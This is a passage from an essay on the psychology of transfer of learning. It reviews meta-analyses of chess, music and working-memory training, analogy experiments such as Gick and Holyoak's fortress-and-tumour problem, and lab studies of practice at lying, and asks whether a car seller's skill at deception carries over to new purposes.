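Banerjee's explanation, quoted by MIT News, is that the pupils "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". The market children seemed to use shortcuts based on round numbers. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they would take 43 × 10 and add 43 to get 473. If the two groups use different methods, the theory of shared elements also predicts poor transfer, whatever the children want the answers for.

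None of these comparisons changes the purpose alone. In the arithmetic version of case B, a child who sells onions for the family would sell them from the same stall, to the same customers, for a school fundraiser. The child would very likely still be able to give change. I suspect the change in the form of the task causes most of the drop in the Indian results, and case B keeps the form the same. Case C changes both the form and the purpose, so the drop between market and school is a stronger reason to doubt transfer in that case.

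### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy has no weights. To turn it into a measure of distance, a researcher would need something like this:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is how much the new task differs from the original on context dimension $i$, and $w_i$ is how much a difference on that dimension hurts performance. Nobody has good values for the weights. If every difference counts as 1 and every weight is 1, case B is at a distance of 1 and case C at 4. If the weight for functional context is 5 instead, the distances are 5 and 8.

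Case C is farther than case B in both calculations, and would be with any positive weights, because it moves at least as far on the functional dimension and also moves on three others. But we can't tell from the formula whether case B is close enough for the skill to carry over.

It also assumes that the moves add up. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, object that taxonomies typically consider one dimension at a time. That isn't quite true of Barnett and Ceci, who place each study on all nine dimensions, but their taxonomy doesn't say how the dimensions combine. Dinsmore and colleagues found that how much one factor matters can depend on another. When they varied two features of probability problems together, in a study of 178 people, prior knowledge predicted success only on problems whose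 underlying structure differed from the practised one.

In one study, nearly 11% of participants couldn't solve the original problem even after studying it. Counting them as failures of transfer would have been a mistake, because they had nothing to transfer. Similarly, someone who has sold bad cars for years may have no skill at deception to transfer.

Some differences that matter for lying have no dimension of their own, such as how well the listener knows the liar. Social context covers whether someone acts alone or with others, but it doesn't distinguish a seller lying to a stranger from one lying to a spouse of twenty years.

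A new purpose can also change how the person feels. A National Academies chapter on training lists motivation, fatigue and stress among the things that can differ between training and performance. Lying can make people feel guilty, which arithmetic usually doesn't. The seller might feel better about deceiving buyers when the money goes to a good cause, or worse about using a charity's name to do it. The stakes may also change, and with them the effort the lie takes. If self-serving lies grow with repetition in a way that lies for others do not, the seller's willingness to lie would also depend on the purpose.

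An experimenter can allow for some of this by including untrained people who lie for the charity. Take the same invented pauses as before, 6 seconds for beginners and 4 for practised sellers, and suppose that lying for the charity adds half a second for everyone. The beginners slow to 6.5 seconds and the practised sellers to 4.5, so the advantage from practice is still 2 seconds. Without the beginners for comparison, the sellers' slowing could be mistaken for a loss of skill. If the new purpose slows only the practised sellers, their advantage shrinks, but the experimenter would still have to find out whether they had lost the skill or just felt uneasy about using it.

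## Chess, music and brain training: the trials of far transfer

Practice at selling bad cars might help with any lie, however unlike a car sale, if years of thinking on their feet strengthened a general ability in sellers, such as memory or reasoning, that every lie draws on. Supporters of the old doctrine of formal discipline believed something like this, and psychologists now study its modern successor, called cognitive training. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala define it as intellectually demanding activity meant to enhance general cognitive ability. The definition covers brain-training apps as well as the chess and music lessons that schools offer in the hope of better marks in maths or reading.

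Researchers have run hundreds of trials of such training, most of them small. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, a 2019 analysis of several kinds of training, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues found that the median group had about 20 people. A trial of that size can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people in each group. Single trials can't settle much, so the argument is mostly about meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many studies and give more weight to the larger ones.

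### Chess

Chess masters are on average more intelligent than other people. That could be because chess makes people more intelligent, or because intelligent people are more likely to take it up and stick with it. To separate these explanations, researchers give chess lessons to ordinary pupils and see whether their other abilities improve.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. *Beyond the 64 Squares*, a conference paper on the same meta-analysis, reports 5,221 participants. The pupils who learned chess scored higher by 0.38 standard deviations in maths, 0.25 in reading and 0.34 in general cognitive ability. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain in maths would be nearly 6 points.

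These figures did not hold up well in a 2019 analysis by Sala and colleagues, who excluded 18 of the 24 studies, mostly for relying on questionnaires, letting pupils volunteer for the chess group, or not testing anyone before the lessons began. With three other studies added, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.27). Only three of the nine studies had an active control group, and in those three the effect was 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25).

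Three studies are too few to show that chess has no effect, and Gobet and Sala concede that chess is the one activity with too few good trials to judge. The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 is still informative. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet also found smaller effects in better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training.

### Music, and a disputed null

Researchers have run many more trials of music lessons. Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis covered 54 studies with 6,984 children aged 3 to 16, and found an average gain of 0.18 on tests of reasoning, memory, language and school subjects. In the 23 studies with active control groups, the gain was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that researchers' optimism about music was unjustified.

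In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the same data with the same program and got 0.23, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.33. Their main objection is that researchers in some studies trained the control children to pick apart the sounds in words, then tested both groups on that skill. The control children needed only near transfer to do well, while the music children needed far transfer. A tie between the groups may therefore be evidence in favour of music training, but it enters the average as a zero.

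Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, which raised the overall effect from 0.18 to 0.21. They then removed studies that had not tested children before the training and seven results that distorted the average, which raised it to 0.23.

The complaint is fair, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.23. Most of the gap comes from Bigand and Tillmann's inclusion of studies with passive control groups, which Sala and Gobet's 0.06 leaves out. Bigand and Tillmann justify this on the grounds that the type of control group made no statistically significant difference in their reanalysis. But chance would produce a difference as large as the one they found about one time in six, so it could easily be real.

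The results also depend heavily on analysts' choices. For a 1999 study of early music lessons, another meta-analysis included six effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.78, while Sala and Gobet included only one, of 0.19. Two other recent meta-analyses put the overall effect of music at 0.26 and 0.28. So it's still unclear whether music lessons improve other abilities. If they do, the benefit is probably about 3 or 4 points on the 15-point scale, which Bigand and Tillmann consider worthwhile because the lessons are cheap and children enjoy them.

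### How gains shrink with distance

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is the most studied target of cognitive training. People with good working memory tend to reason well and do well at school, so researchers hoped that training it would improve everything that depends on it. A common exercise is the n-back task, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item shown a set number of steps earlier, such as two.

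Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills*, pooled 43 studies with 2,140 people whose average age was 60 or over. They sorted the outcome tests by how much they resembled the training, so their figures illustrate transfer distance well. The last two columns of the table are simple arithmetic on their effect sizes.

| What the researchers tested | Effect size (g) | Points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 | Share of the gain on the practised tasks |
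|---|---|---|---|
| The practised tasks | 0.877 | 13.2 | 100% |
| Variants of a practised task | 0.345 | 5.2 | 39% |
| Other common tests of short-term or working memory | 0.225 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Memory for material such as word lists | 0.191 | 2.9 | 22% |
| Reasoning, speed, language and self-control | 0.121 | 1.8 | 14% |
| The same abilities, active control groups only | −0.008 | −0.1 | None |

The three middle rows together make up near transfer, with an average of 0.274. For instance, people who practised an n-back task with positions on a screen might take an n-back test with words. More than half of the advantage is already gone here. On tests of reasoning, trained people are less than 2 points ahead, and this lead depends entirely on the comparison group. They gained 0.262 on these tests compared with people who had done nothing demanding, but nothing compared with people who had spent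 the same time on some other demanding task.

The shares are rough. Only 28 of the studies tested the practised tasks, so the rows don't all describe the same people. The gain on the practised tasks is also probably overestimated, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Correcting for this and for extreme results lowers that gain to about 0.5 and near transfer to between 0.16 and 0.25, which would make near transfer a third to a half of the gain on the practised tasks.

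The results in the middle rows could come from better memory or from tricks that work on memory tests. Sala and colleagues favour the tricks, partly because younger adults improved more than older adults on the practised tasks (1.17 against 0.88) but showed no more near transfer (0.21 against 0.27). If training improved memory itself, the group that gained more on the practised tasks should also have gained more on other memory tests.

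Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, found the same pattern in a commercial programme that schools and clinics use. Trainees spend five weeks playing memory games that get harder as the player improves. Across 50 studies, they did better on memory tests, especially ones resembling the games. The effects on attention, intelligence, language and maths were close to zero.

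### All the programmes together

The 2019 analysis was a second-order meta-analysis, which means that Sala and colleagues averaged the results of other meta-analyses. It drew on 332 samples with 21,968 people. Near transfer, which they could assess only for working-memory training, had an average effect of 0.30. With active control groups and a correction for unpublished results, it was 0.19. The far-transfer results were:

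| Training and trainees | All studies (g) | Studies with active control groups (g) | Samples with active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 16 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | 25 |
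| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | 4 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Games combined with exercise, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.04 | 134 |

When Sala and colleagues also corrected for unpublished results, the 0.04 became 0.00. Their choice of correction method was biased towards zero, because when the main method found no clear effect, they generally used the method whose estimate was nearest to zero. The bias makes little practical difference, since 0.04 is only about half a point on the 15-point scale.

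Gobet and Sala conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist." The full title of their paper calls cognitive training "a field in search of a phenomenon". They argue that researchers have mistaken random scatter for real differences between programmes, and illustrate this with a statistics textbook's example of 30 simulated studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employers. A computer generated all 30 results from one population with a correlation of 0.33. The correlations in the studies range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 are statistically significant. By chance, the link appears stronger in large organisations than in small ones, and a reader can easily think of reasons why.

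Meta-analysts can estimate how much study results differ beyond what chance would produce. For far transfer, Gobet and Sala put that figure near zero, so they see no sign that any programme succeeds where the others fail.

In 2019, 48 researchers objected that each kind of training differs from the others, so lumping them under one label is unhelpful. Gobet and Sala reply that whether the kinds differ in their effects should be tested, and that they tested it and found no difference. Their reply is strong for working memory training, which has dozens of trials, but weaker for chess or for older people playing video games, since real differences could easily go unnoticed among three or four small studies.

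Researchers also disagree about control groups. A 2020 review by Au and colleagues found that people in active and passive control groups performed about equally well, which would mean that the choice of control group hardly matters. Gobet and Sala object that the review counted some studies more than once, left out work after 2016 and mixed near transfer with far transfer.

Some researchers suggest that training helps certain people even though the average effect is about zero. This is possible, but there is no good evidence for it. Gobet and Sala object that if some people gain while the average is exactly zero, the training must harm others, which they consider absurd. Their objection requires an average of exactly zero, and the trials can't establish that. If one person in ten gained 0.3 and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.03, which the trials could not distinguish from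 zero.

### Twenty years after the ACTIVE trial

The longest follow-up in the field had a more hopeful result. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in the ACTIVE trial recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group practised finding things quickly on a computer screen, a second learned memory techniques, a third practised spotting patterns in series, and the fourth had no training or contact. The trained groups had up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who had completed at least eight to receive booster sessions 11 and 35 months after the start.

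According to UF Health's *decades later brain training lowers dementia risk*, people in all three trained groups reported less difficulty after five years with cooking, taking medication and managing money. These reports are hard to interpret, because people who remember being trained may expect to cope better. After ten years, the speed and reasoning groups still did better at what they had practised. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) wrote in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

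Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, avoided the problem of self-reports by checking the insurance records of 2,021 of the participants for dementia diagnoses. Within twenty years, 48.7% of the untrained group had a diagnosis, compared with 43.6% of the speed group, 44.8% of the memory group and 44.4% of the reasoning group. None of the trained groups differed significantly from the untrained group.

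Coe and colleagues found a difference when they split the groups by boosters. Among people who had speed training and were assigned to boosters, 39.8% had a dementia diagnosis, and the rate of new diagnoses was about a quarter lower than in the untrained group (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.59 to 0.95). Speed training without boosters made no difference (hazard ratio 1.01). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) rightly limits the claim to people who also had the follow-up sessions.

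The lack of an active control group matters less here than in most trials, because expecting to improve is unlikely to prevent a diagnosis twenty years later. But Coe and colleagues compared six subgroups with the untrained group, and only one comparison was significant after they adjusted for age, health and other differences. The people who had boosters had all completed at least eight sessions, so they were probably more persistent than the average person in the untrained group, and perhaps healthier. A fairer test takes the people in the speed group who were eligible for boosters and compares those chosen for them at random with those not chosen. The ratio for that comparison was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline. The researchers' advance plan did not mention boosters, an omission they call an oversight, and one of them owns stock in the company that sells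 the speed training.

The result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that brain training prevents dementia. Even if it held up, it would not show that training strengthens the mind in general, since delaying a disease is different from making healthy people better at reasoning.

### What the nulls imply for deception

If a researcher taught people to hide faults from car buyers for two months, then tested their reasoning, memory and maths, we should expect them to do no better than people who had spent the two months on some other demanding task. That is the pattern in trials of other kinds of training. Psychologists have tried something similar with young children, but for adults these trials are the best guide there is. They weaken the claim that practice at lying makes someone generally cleverer, or more cunning, if cunning means an ability to outthink people at whatever they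 are doing.

Many of the trials lasted only weeks, whereas a seller may have lied for twenty years. But Sala and colleagues found no sign that longer memory training worked better for older people, and the duration of music lessons made no clear difference either. They also point out that years of schooling have only a modest effect on general ability. Even if a long career does keep the mind sharp, a seller who describes cars honestly also has to remember stock, read customers and answer awkward questions. The honest seller is like an active control group, and the trials give no reason to expect the dishonest seller to be any sharper.

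This also counts against the idea that lying strengthens a general ability, which then helps with every other lie. For that to happen, practice would have to raise the ability, and the ability would have to make people better liars. The trials are evidence against the first condition. As for the second, fluid intelligence was the only ability that made a difference in Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues' experiment, and training doesn't improve scores on reasoning tests when compared with active control groups.

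The zeros in these meta-analyses don't bear on whether a liar can use the same skill for a new purpose. In their analysis of music, Sala and Gobet left out every test of musical skill, such as telling pitches or rhythms apart. They were right to, because they wanted to know whether music lessons improve other abilities, and nobody doubts that they improve music. Treating deception the same way would mean discarding every test of lying. That would exclude case B, because the seller who hides faults for a charity is still lying to car buyers. The chess equivalent of case B is a child who learned chess for a school project and now plays for pocket money, and the meta-analyses pooled no trials of that kind.

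Even if far transfer is zero, it doesn't follow that skill at deceiving won't carry over from selling for a commission to selling for a charity. In these trials, a test counts as far when it draws on different abilities from the practised task, and the two kinds of sale draw on the same abilities. If anything, the charity sale belongs with the practised tasks in the first row of the table for older adults. But none of the researchers varied people's reasons for doing those tasks, so the trials don't show that the skill carries over to a new purpose, either.

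Hiding an illness from family (case C) is different, because the seller needs new answers for new listeners. In the table for older adults, even a variant of the practised memory exercise showed only about two-fifths of the gain. Skill at deception may transfer better. People who switched to Emacs in the text-editor experiment kept about 60% of the benefit, probably because they had learned ways of planning an edit that were still useful, whereas memory exercises may teach little besides how to do memory exercises. We don't know which of these lying resembles more, but the figures give a reason to expect losses in case C from the change of listeners, subject and setting, whether or not the new purpose matters.

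They also bear on how large those losses might be. The more generous estimate for case C, 70%, came from Taatgen's theory of smaller steps. In their review of older adults, Sala and colleagues treat the null results as evidence against that theory. This is a little harsh, because the theory predicts transfer only between tasks that share steps, and many of the pooled tests may share very few with the training. Still, if useful small steps were common, some of those tests should have shown clear gains against active control groups, but the results varied hardly more than chance would produce. This is a reason to trust the 70% estimate less.

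The trials also provide no evidence about willingness to deceive. Researchers measured test performance, and a memory exercise gives no one a reason to be more or less honest.

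## General principles, and noticing where they apply

Years of lying may not sharpen a seller's memory or reasoning, but the seller may still have learned something about how people get fooled. A rival to the theory of shared elements holds that such understanding is what transfers, and that someone who grasps why a method works can use the idea on a task that looks nothing like the practised one.

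### Darts under water

Charles Judd, an American psychologist, published the best-known early evidence that learning a general principle can help transfer in 1908. Schoolboys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Judd explained this to one group before they started, while the other group only practised. According to the National Research Council, the two groups did equally well when the target was 12 inches down. When it was 4 inches down, the boys who had heard the explanation did much better.

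Seen from almost straight above, water looks about three-quarters as deep as it is. A target 12 inches down seems to be at 9 inches, and one 4 inches down seems to be at 3, so the error shrinks from 3 inches to 1. Throwing at a slant makes the errors bigger, but they still shrink as the water gets shallower. A boy who had only got used to aiming a certain distance off would overcorrect in the shallower water, while a boy who knew that the water caused the error could expect it to change with the depth.

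Thorndike counted general principles among the elements that two tasks can share, so the two theories conflict less than they seem to. Judd's boys could easily see that the lesson about light was relevant, because they were still throwing darts into water. The relevance of earlier learning is even easier to see in case B, where the seller hides the same faults for a charity, because the task hasn't changed. In case C the seller hides an illness from family, and may not see that anything learned on the forecourt applies.

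### The fortress and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people notice that an idea applies when the new task looks completely different. They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor can't operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives a strong dose.

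Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are laid with mines that a large force would set off but small groups would not. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road to converge on the fortress.

| What students had before the tumour problem | Hint that a story might help | Found the converging rays |
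|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% |
| Fortress story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two irrelevant stories | Yes | 92% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two irrelevant stories | No | 20% |
| Fortress story, memorised alone | No | 43% |
| The same people as in the row above, after a hint | Yes | 76% |

The third and fourth rows come from an experiment with only 27 people, but the gap is too big to be due to chance. Both groups remembered the story equally well, and people who got the hint were told only that one of the earlier stories might help, not which one or how. Of the 15 people who got no hint, 12 said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories. Two of the three who succeeded gave incomplete answers and hadn't considered the stories either, so perhaps only one person in 15 noticed the connection.

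A rough way to express this is the share of the possible benefit that people get without help:

$$\text{share noticed} = \frac{\text{rate without hint} - \text{rate without story}}{\text{rate with hint} - \text{rate without story}}$$

People who memorised the fortress story with the irrelevant stories got (20 − 8) / (92 − 8), or about 14%, of the possible benefit, while those who memorised it alone got (43 − 8) / (76 − 8), or about 51%. So about half to six-sevenths of the benefit was lost because people had a usable idea but didn't realise that it applied.

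### The same method for another purpose

In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave some students a version of the story in which the general wants to stage a parade that the whole country can see and hear. The fortress, the roads and the division of the army are the same. Both groups had the hint, but 49% of the students who read the parade version solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack.

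People who learned the same method for a different purpose made less use of it, but the change of purpose also changed what the method does. Converging on the fortress wins the battle, whereas in the parade it hardly matters that the soldiers end up in the same place. For the seller, this is like learning the remark about the new tyres as an honest selling point and then not seeing that it would also dodge a question about rust. A seller in case B uses the remark to dodge the question regardless of whether the money goes on commission or to charity, so the parade result gives little reason to expect the change of purpose to cause trouble there.

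Stories can also mislead. Of the students who read that the general dug a tunnel under the mines, 80% proposed operating on the patient or pushing a tube through to the tumour, although the problem ruled out an operation. Only 43% of the other students proposed this. Students who had read a story also came up with fewer ideas of other kinds. A seller who thinks of a forecourt trick at home may therefore settle for it too soon, even if telling the family nothing would work better.

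### What helps people notice

In 1983, the same two researchers had people read two stories with the same solution and write about how they were alike. According to the review chapter *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, reading two stories from different fields more than doubled the share who solved the tumour problem without a hint. Of those who described the common idea well, 91% solved the problem without a hint, compared with 40% of those whose descriptions were middling and 30% of those whose descriptions were poor. Some of this difference may arise because good problem solvers also write good descriptions.

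People who were only told the principle found the solution 66% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people who read stories. A new seller who hears "keep control of what the buyer sees" from a colleague may therefore learn less than one who has watched the tactic work on two very different buyers.

Unprompted transfer is easily disrupted, even after people have read two stories. *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer* (Needham and Begg, 1991) cites an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg in which transfer disappeared when a different experimenter handed out the tumour problem in a different ink and typeface. In one experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people compared three stories in detail, and only about half then solved the problem.

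Needham and Begg got much higher rates of transfer by changing how people studied. They gave 60 students five stories and then five puzzles with matching solutions. At most 10% of people can solve these puzzles unaided. Half of the students tried to memorise each story, and the other half tried to explain why its solution was right. These explanations were nearly always wrong, and the experimenter then explained the solution to everybody. Without any hint, the students who had tried to explain solved 90% of the puzzles and the memorisers solved 69%.

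Students barely improved on the later puzzles, which suggests they did not gradually catch on that the stories matched the puzzles. The memorisers remembered the stories better, so what they lacked was a way of thinking about them as problems. By the same logic, a seller who has wondered why a buyer stopped asking about the gearbox, even after getting the reason wrong, may be better prepared to deceive people at home than one who has only memorised a script.

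### Detterman's objection and a reply

A sceptic can read the fortress results as evidence that transfer hardly happens. In the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are. He said that most studies fail to find it and the others find it only by very generous criteria. By this standard, the 92% doesn't count, because the experimenter pointed out the connection and the students followed an instruction. Only the 20% is a test of spontaneous transfer, and it is barely better than the result for students who read no story. Econlib's *More golden advice from Douglas Detterman* (2011) quotes his practical advice, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them."

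I think Detterman is right that success after a hint is not spontaneous transfer, and spontaneous transfer is what matters for case C. His claim that transfer is rare is weaker. The transfer rates of 69% and 90% in Needham and Begg's experiment came without a hint, so how often people transfer depends a lot on how they learned.

Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, object that this leaves out people who adapt what they know. They cite a study of Brazilian bookmakers who all handled routine bets similarly, but those with more schooling were better at working out unusual ones, although this is only a correlation. A seller whose habit of keeping awkward paperwork out of buyers' sight leads them to hide an appointment card for the first time is also adapting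 rather than repeating.

Bransford and Schwartz gave a fuller reply in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). They compare the usual test to keeping a jury away from outside information, because people get one attempt at a new problem, with no feedback and no one to ask. They propose measuring instead whether earlier learning helps people learn the new task faster. In the text-editor experiments, for instance, the benefit of knowing another editor was much clearer on the second day than on the first.

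Their best evidence is an experiment on teaching psychology students about memory. One group looked for patterns in simplified results from real experiments and then heard a lecture. A second group summarised a textbook chapter and then heard the same lecture. A third group studied the results twice and heard no lecture. The first group did much better than the other two at predicting the outcome of a new experiment. A test before the lecture would probably have shown little benefit from studying the results.

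Bransford and Schwartz also describe a study in which ten-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles in their state. Neither group produced a workable plan, but the college students asked better questions, such as which ecosystems support eagles. They attribute this to the college students' education, but those students were also about ten years older, and asking a good question is not the same as solving the problem.

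For case C, this suggests comparing the seller over several weeks with someone who has never deceived for a living. Suppose both pause for 6 seconds before answering the first awkward question about their health. If the seller's pause falls to 4.5 seconds after a week and the other person's falls only to 5.5, the seller has learned faster, and a test on the first evening would not have shown this difference.

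Deception is a bad setting for this kind of learning, though, because liars get little feedback. A family that catches the seller lying on the first evening will also be more suspicious on the second. If transfer appears only after a few failures, it may come too late to help.

### One principle, two deceptions

"Control the evidence that the listener sees" is a principle the seller could have learned in case A, and it doesn't mention money, cars or any other purpose. The forecourt and the home match in much the same way as the fortress and the tumour:

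| | Selling the car | Hiding the illness |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener mustn't learn | The gearbox slips | The seller is ill |
| What would give it away | A steep hill | An appointment card on the fridge |
| What the deceiver does | Chooses a flat route for the test drive | Keeps the card in a coat pocket |

If the seller has understood the principle, a change of purpose shouldn't affect how well it works, but it could affect whether the seller thinks of it. Whitehead called knowledge that people have but fail to use "inert knowledge". In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, Schwartz applies the term to students who pass a test and then can't tell which of their ideas fits a new situation.

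### Does the motive act as a hint?

Deceivers arguably need less help than Gick and Holyoak's students. Nothing about a tumour brings an army to mind, but a seller who wants to hide an illness is already thinking about hiding something, and has been hiding things from buyers for years. Wanting to mislead someone would then remind the seller of earlier deceptions, much as the experimenter's hint pointed the students back to the army story. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* suggests that noticing an analogy is very similar to remembering to do something you had intended to do. If so, keeping the intention to deceive in mind all evening might also help the seller notice the analogy.

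This is an inference from experiments about armies and rays, none of which involved a lie, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Described broadly, the general and the doctor share the aim of overcoming something without harming what surrounds it, but most students still missed the connection. A shared motive can help only if the person thinks of the two aims in the same terms.

A seller who misleads customers and also hides bad news from their mother might call the first "closing a sale" and the second "not worrying Mum", and never think of either as deception. In that case the purpose would affect whether the skill carried over, because it would determine which memories came to mind.

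Experiments on negotiation also count against the argument. In a study described in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, Gentner and colleagues (2003) taught business students a negotiating principle through example cases and then had them negotiate. Presumably all of them wanted a good deal, but those who had compared the cases were more than twice as likely to use the principle as those who had only described them. Wanting a good deal was not enough to bring the principle to mind, or at least not in a usable form.

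The seller, however, has had years of practice, while the students in these experiments spent only minutes or hours with their examples. Dealing with hundreds of different buyers is a bit like comparing many stories, and training on a wide variety of tricks might help for the same reason. My guess is the motive helps a practised deceiver noticeably, but less than a direct hint would.

An experiment could test this by having people memorise a story in which a smuggler lets a customs officer "discover" an undeclared bottle of whisky, so that the officer stops searching. The principle is that people trust what they find out for themselves. This is less obvious than hiding the evidence, so the story has room to help. Half would then face a problem that calls for deception, in which someone wants to hide hospital visits from a sister and could leave a dentist's receipt where she will find it.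 The other half would face an honest problem with the same solution, in which a nurse wants a patient to believe true advice about salt and could let the patient measure their own blood pressure before and after cutting down. Within each half, some people would get a hint, some would not, and others would try the problem without having read the story.

Suppose 10% of people solve each problem without the story, and 90% solve it with the story and a hint. If 20% solve the honest problem with the story but no hint, the share who noticed that the story applied is (20 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 13%. If 70% solve the deceptive problem under the same conditions, the share is 60/80, or 75%, and the motive has most of the effect of a hint. If the two shares are about equal, the motive adds nothing.

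The experimenters could test the effect of purpose by giving some people a different story, in which the same trick keeps a nosy child from finding a birthday present. If those people think of the dentist's receipt more often than the people who read about the smuggler, then people organize tricks in memory by purpose. They would be more likely to recall a trick learned for gain when they next wanted to gain something, even if the trick would work just as well for a kinder purpose.

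## Practice at lying in adults: which lies get easier

Over the past twenty years, a few groups of psychologists have had adults practise lying and then tested whether it became easier. The lies are trivial, but both the practice and the test involve deception, so the results are more relevant to the car seller than those of any trial of chess or memory games.

### The Sheffield lie test

The usual tool is the Sheffield lie test, which Spence and colleagues developed at Sheffield University. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?*, a brain stimulation study, describes the procedure. People first fill in a questionnaire about what they have done that day, such as whether they bought a newspaper. The same items then appear on a screen one at a time, with the labels "yes" and "no". People have to answer truthfully if the labels are yellow, say, and lie if they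 are blue. Someone who bought a newspaper then presses "yes" for yellow and "no" for blue. Each item appears in both colours, so researchers can compare a lie with a true answer about the same thing.

The lie effect is the extra time that lying takes:

$$\text{lie effect} = \text{average time to lie} - \text{average time to tell the truth}$$

Someone who averages 1,600 milliseconds (ms) for lies and 1,420 ms for truths has a lie effect of 180 ms. Researchers can also subtract errors on truths from errors on lies. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues pooled 114 computerised experiments on lying and found an average lie effect of 180 ms. The true average, allowing for unpublished studies, is probably somewhat smaller, but lies were not significantly faster than truths in any of the 114 experiments.

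If lying takes longer because people have to suppress the true answer, practice might shorten the delay by making them better at holding back the truth in general, which should help with every lie. Or they might just memorise the answer "no" to the newspaper question, which would help only with that lie.

### Lying more often

In *The Ease of Lying* (2011), Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues varied how often 63 students lied. All the students lied on half of one set of questions and told the truth on the other half. These were mixed with filler questions, on which one group always lied, another always told the truth, and a control group lied half the time. Overall, the three groups lied on 75%, 25% and 50% of the questions. The researchers then compared the groups on the first set, where everyone had lied equally often.

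The frequent liars made slightly more mistakes when telling the truth than when lying, the reverse of the usual pattern. Their lie effect in response times was no longer statistically significant, but it wasn't significantly smaller than the control group's either, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The clearest change was in the students who mostly told the truth, whose lie effect was more than three times the control group's when measured in standard deviations (2.57 against 0.77). So the evidence here that frequent truth-telling makes lying harder is stronger than the evidence that frequent lying makes it easier.

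Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, came closer to removing the gap. They had 48 people in China sort names, dates and towns by pressing a key for "self" or "other". In the truthful block people answered honestly, and in the deceptive block they denied their own name, birthday and home town and claimed a stranger's. Everyone did the task twice, with one of three things in between:

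| Between the two tests | Gap between lying and truth-telling before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated visual task | No significant change | No significant change |
| Seeing their own results, with instructions to lie faster and more accurately | 112 ms | 63 ms |
| The same instructions, plus 360 practice trials | 109 ms | 16 ms |

The remaining 16 ms could easily be chance, though with only 16 people in the group a small real gap could have gone unnoticed. Instructions alone narrowed the gap by 49 ms and instructions with practice narrowed it by 93 ms, so about half of the improvement came from people knowing that hesitation gave them away and trying to avoid it. A tip like "don't hesitate" could help with any lie. The benefit of the 360 practice trials may be narrower, because people practised on the same six names, dates and towns used in the second test. Hu and colleagues didn't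 test them on anything else.

In earlier experiments, repeating a mixture of lies and truths didn't seem to make lying much easier. Johnson and colleagues (2005) had people lie about which words they had seen before, and practice didn't change how much harder lying was than telling the truth. Vendemia and colleagues (2005) found no change in response times, although the gap in errors between lies and truths shrank. People in both experiments also told the truth repeatedly throughout, which may have undone the practice. When Suchotzki and colleagues pooled experiments, the lie effect was no smaller in tests with more trials.

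### Practised lies and other lies

*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the benefit of practice lasts and whether it spreads to other lies. The researchers recruited 45 students at Ghent University and excluded three for making too many errors, which left three groups of 14. Each student completed 924 trials: 24 to learn the rules, 180 to measure the lie effect before training, 540 of training, and 180 to measure the effect again.

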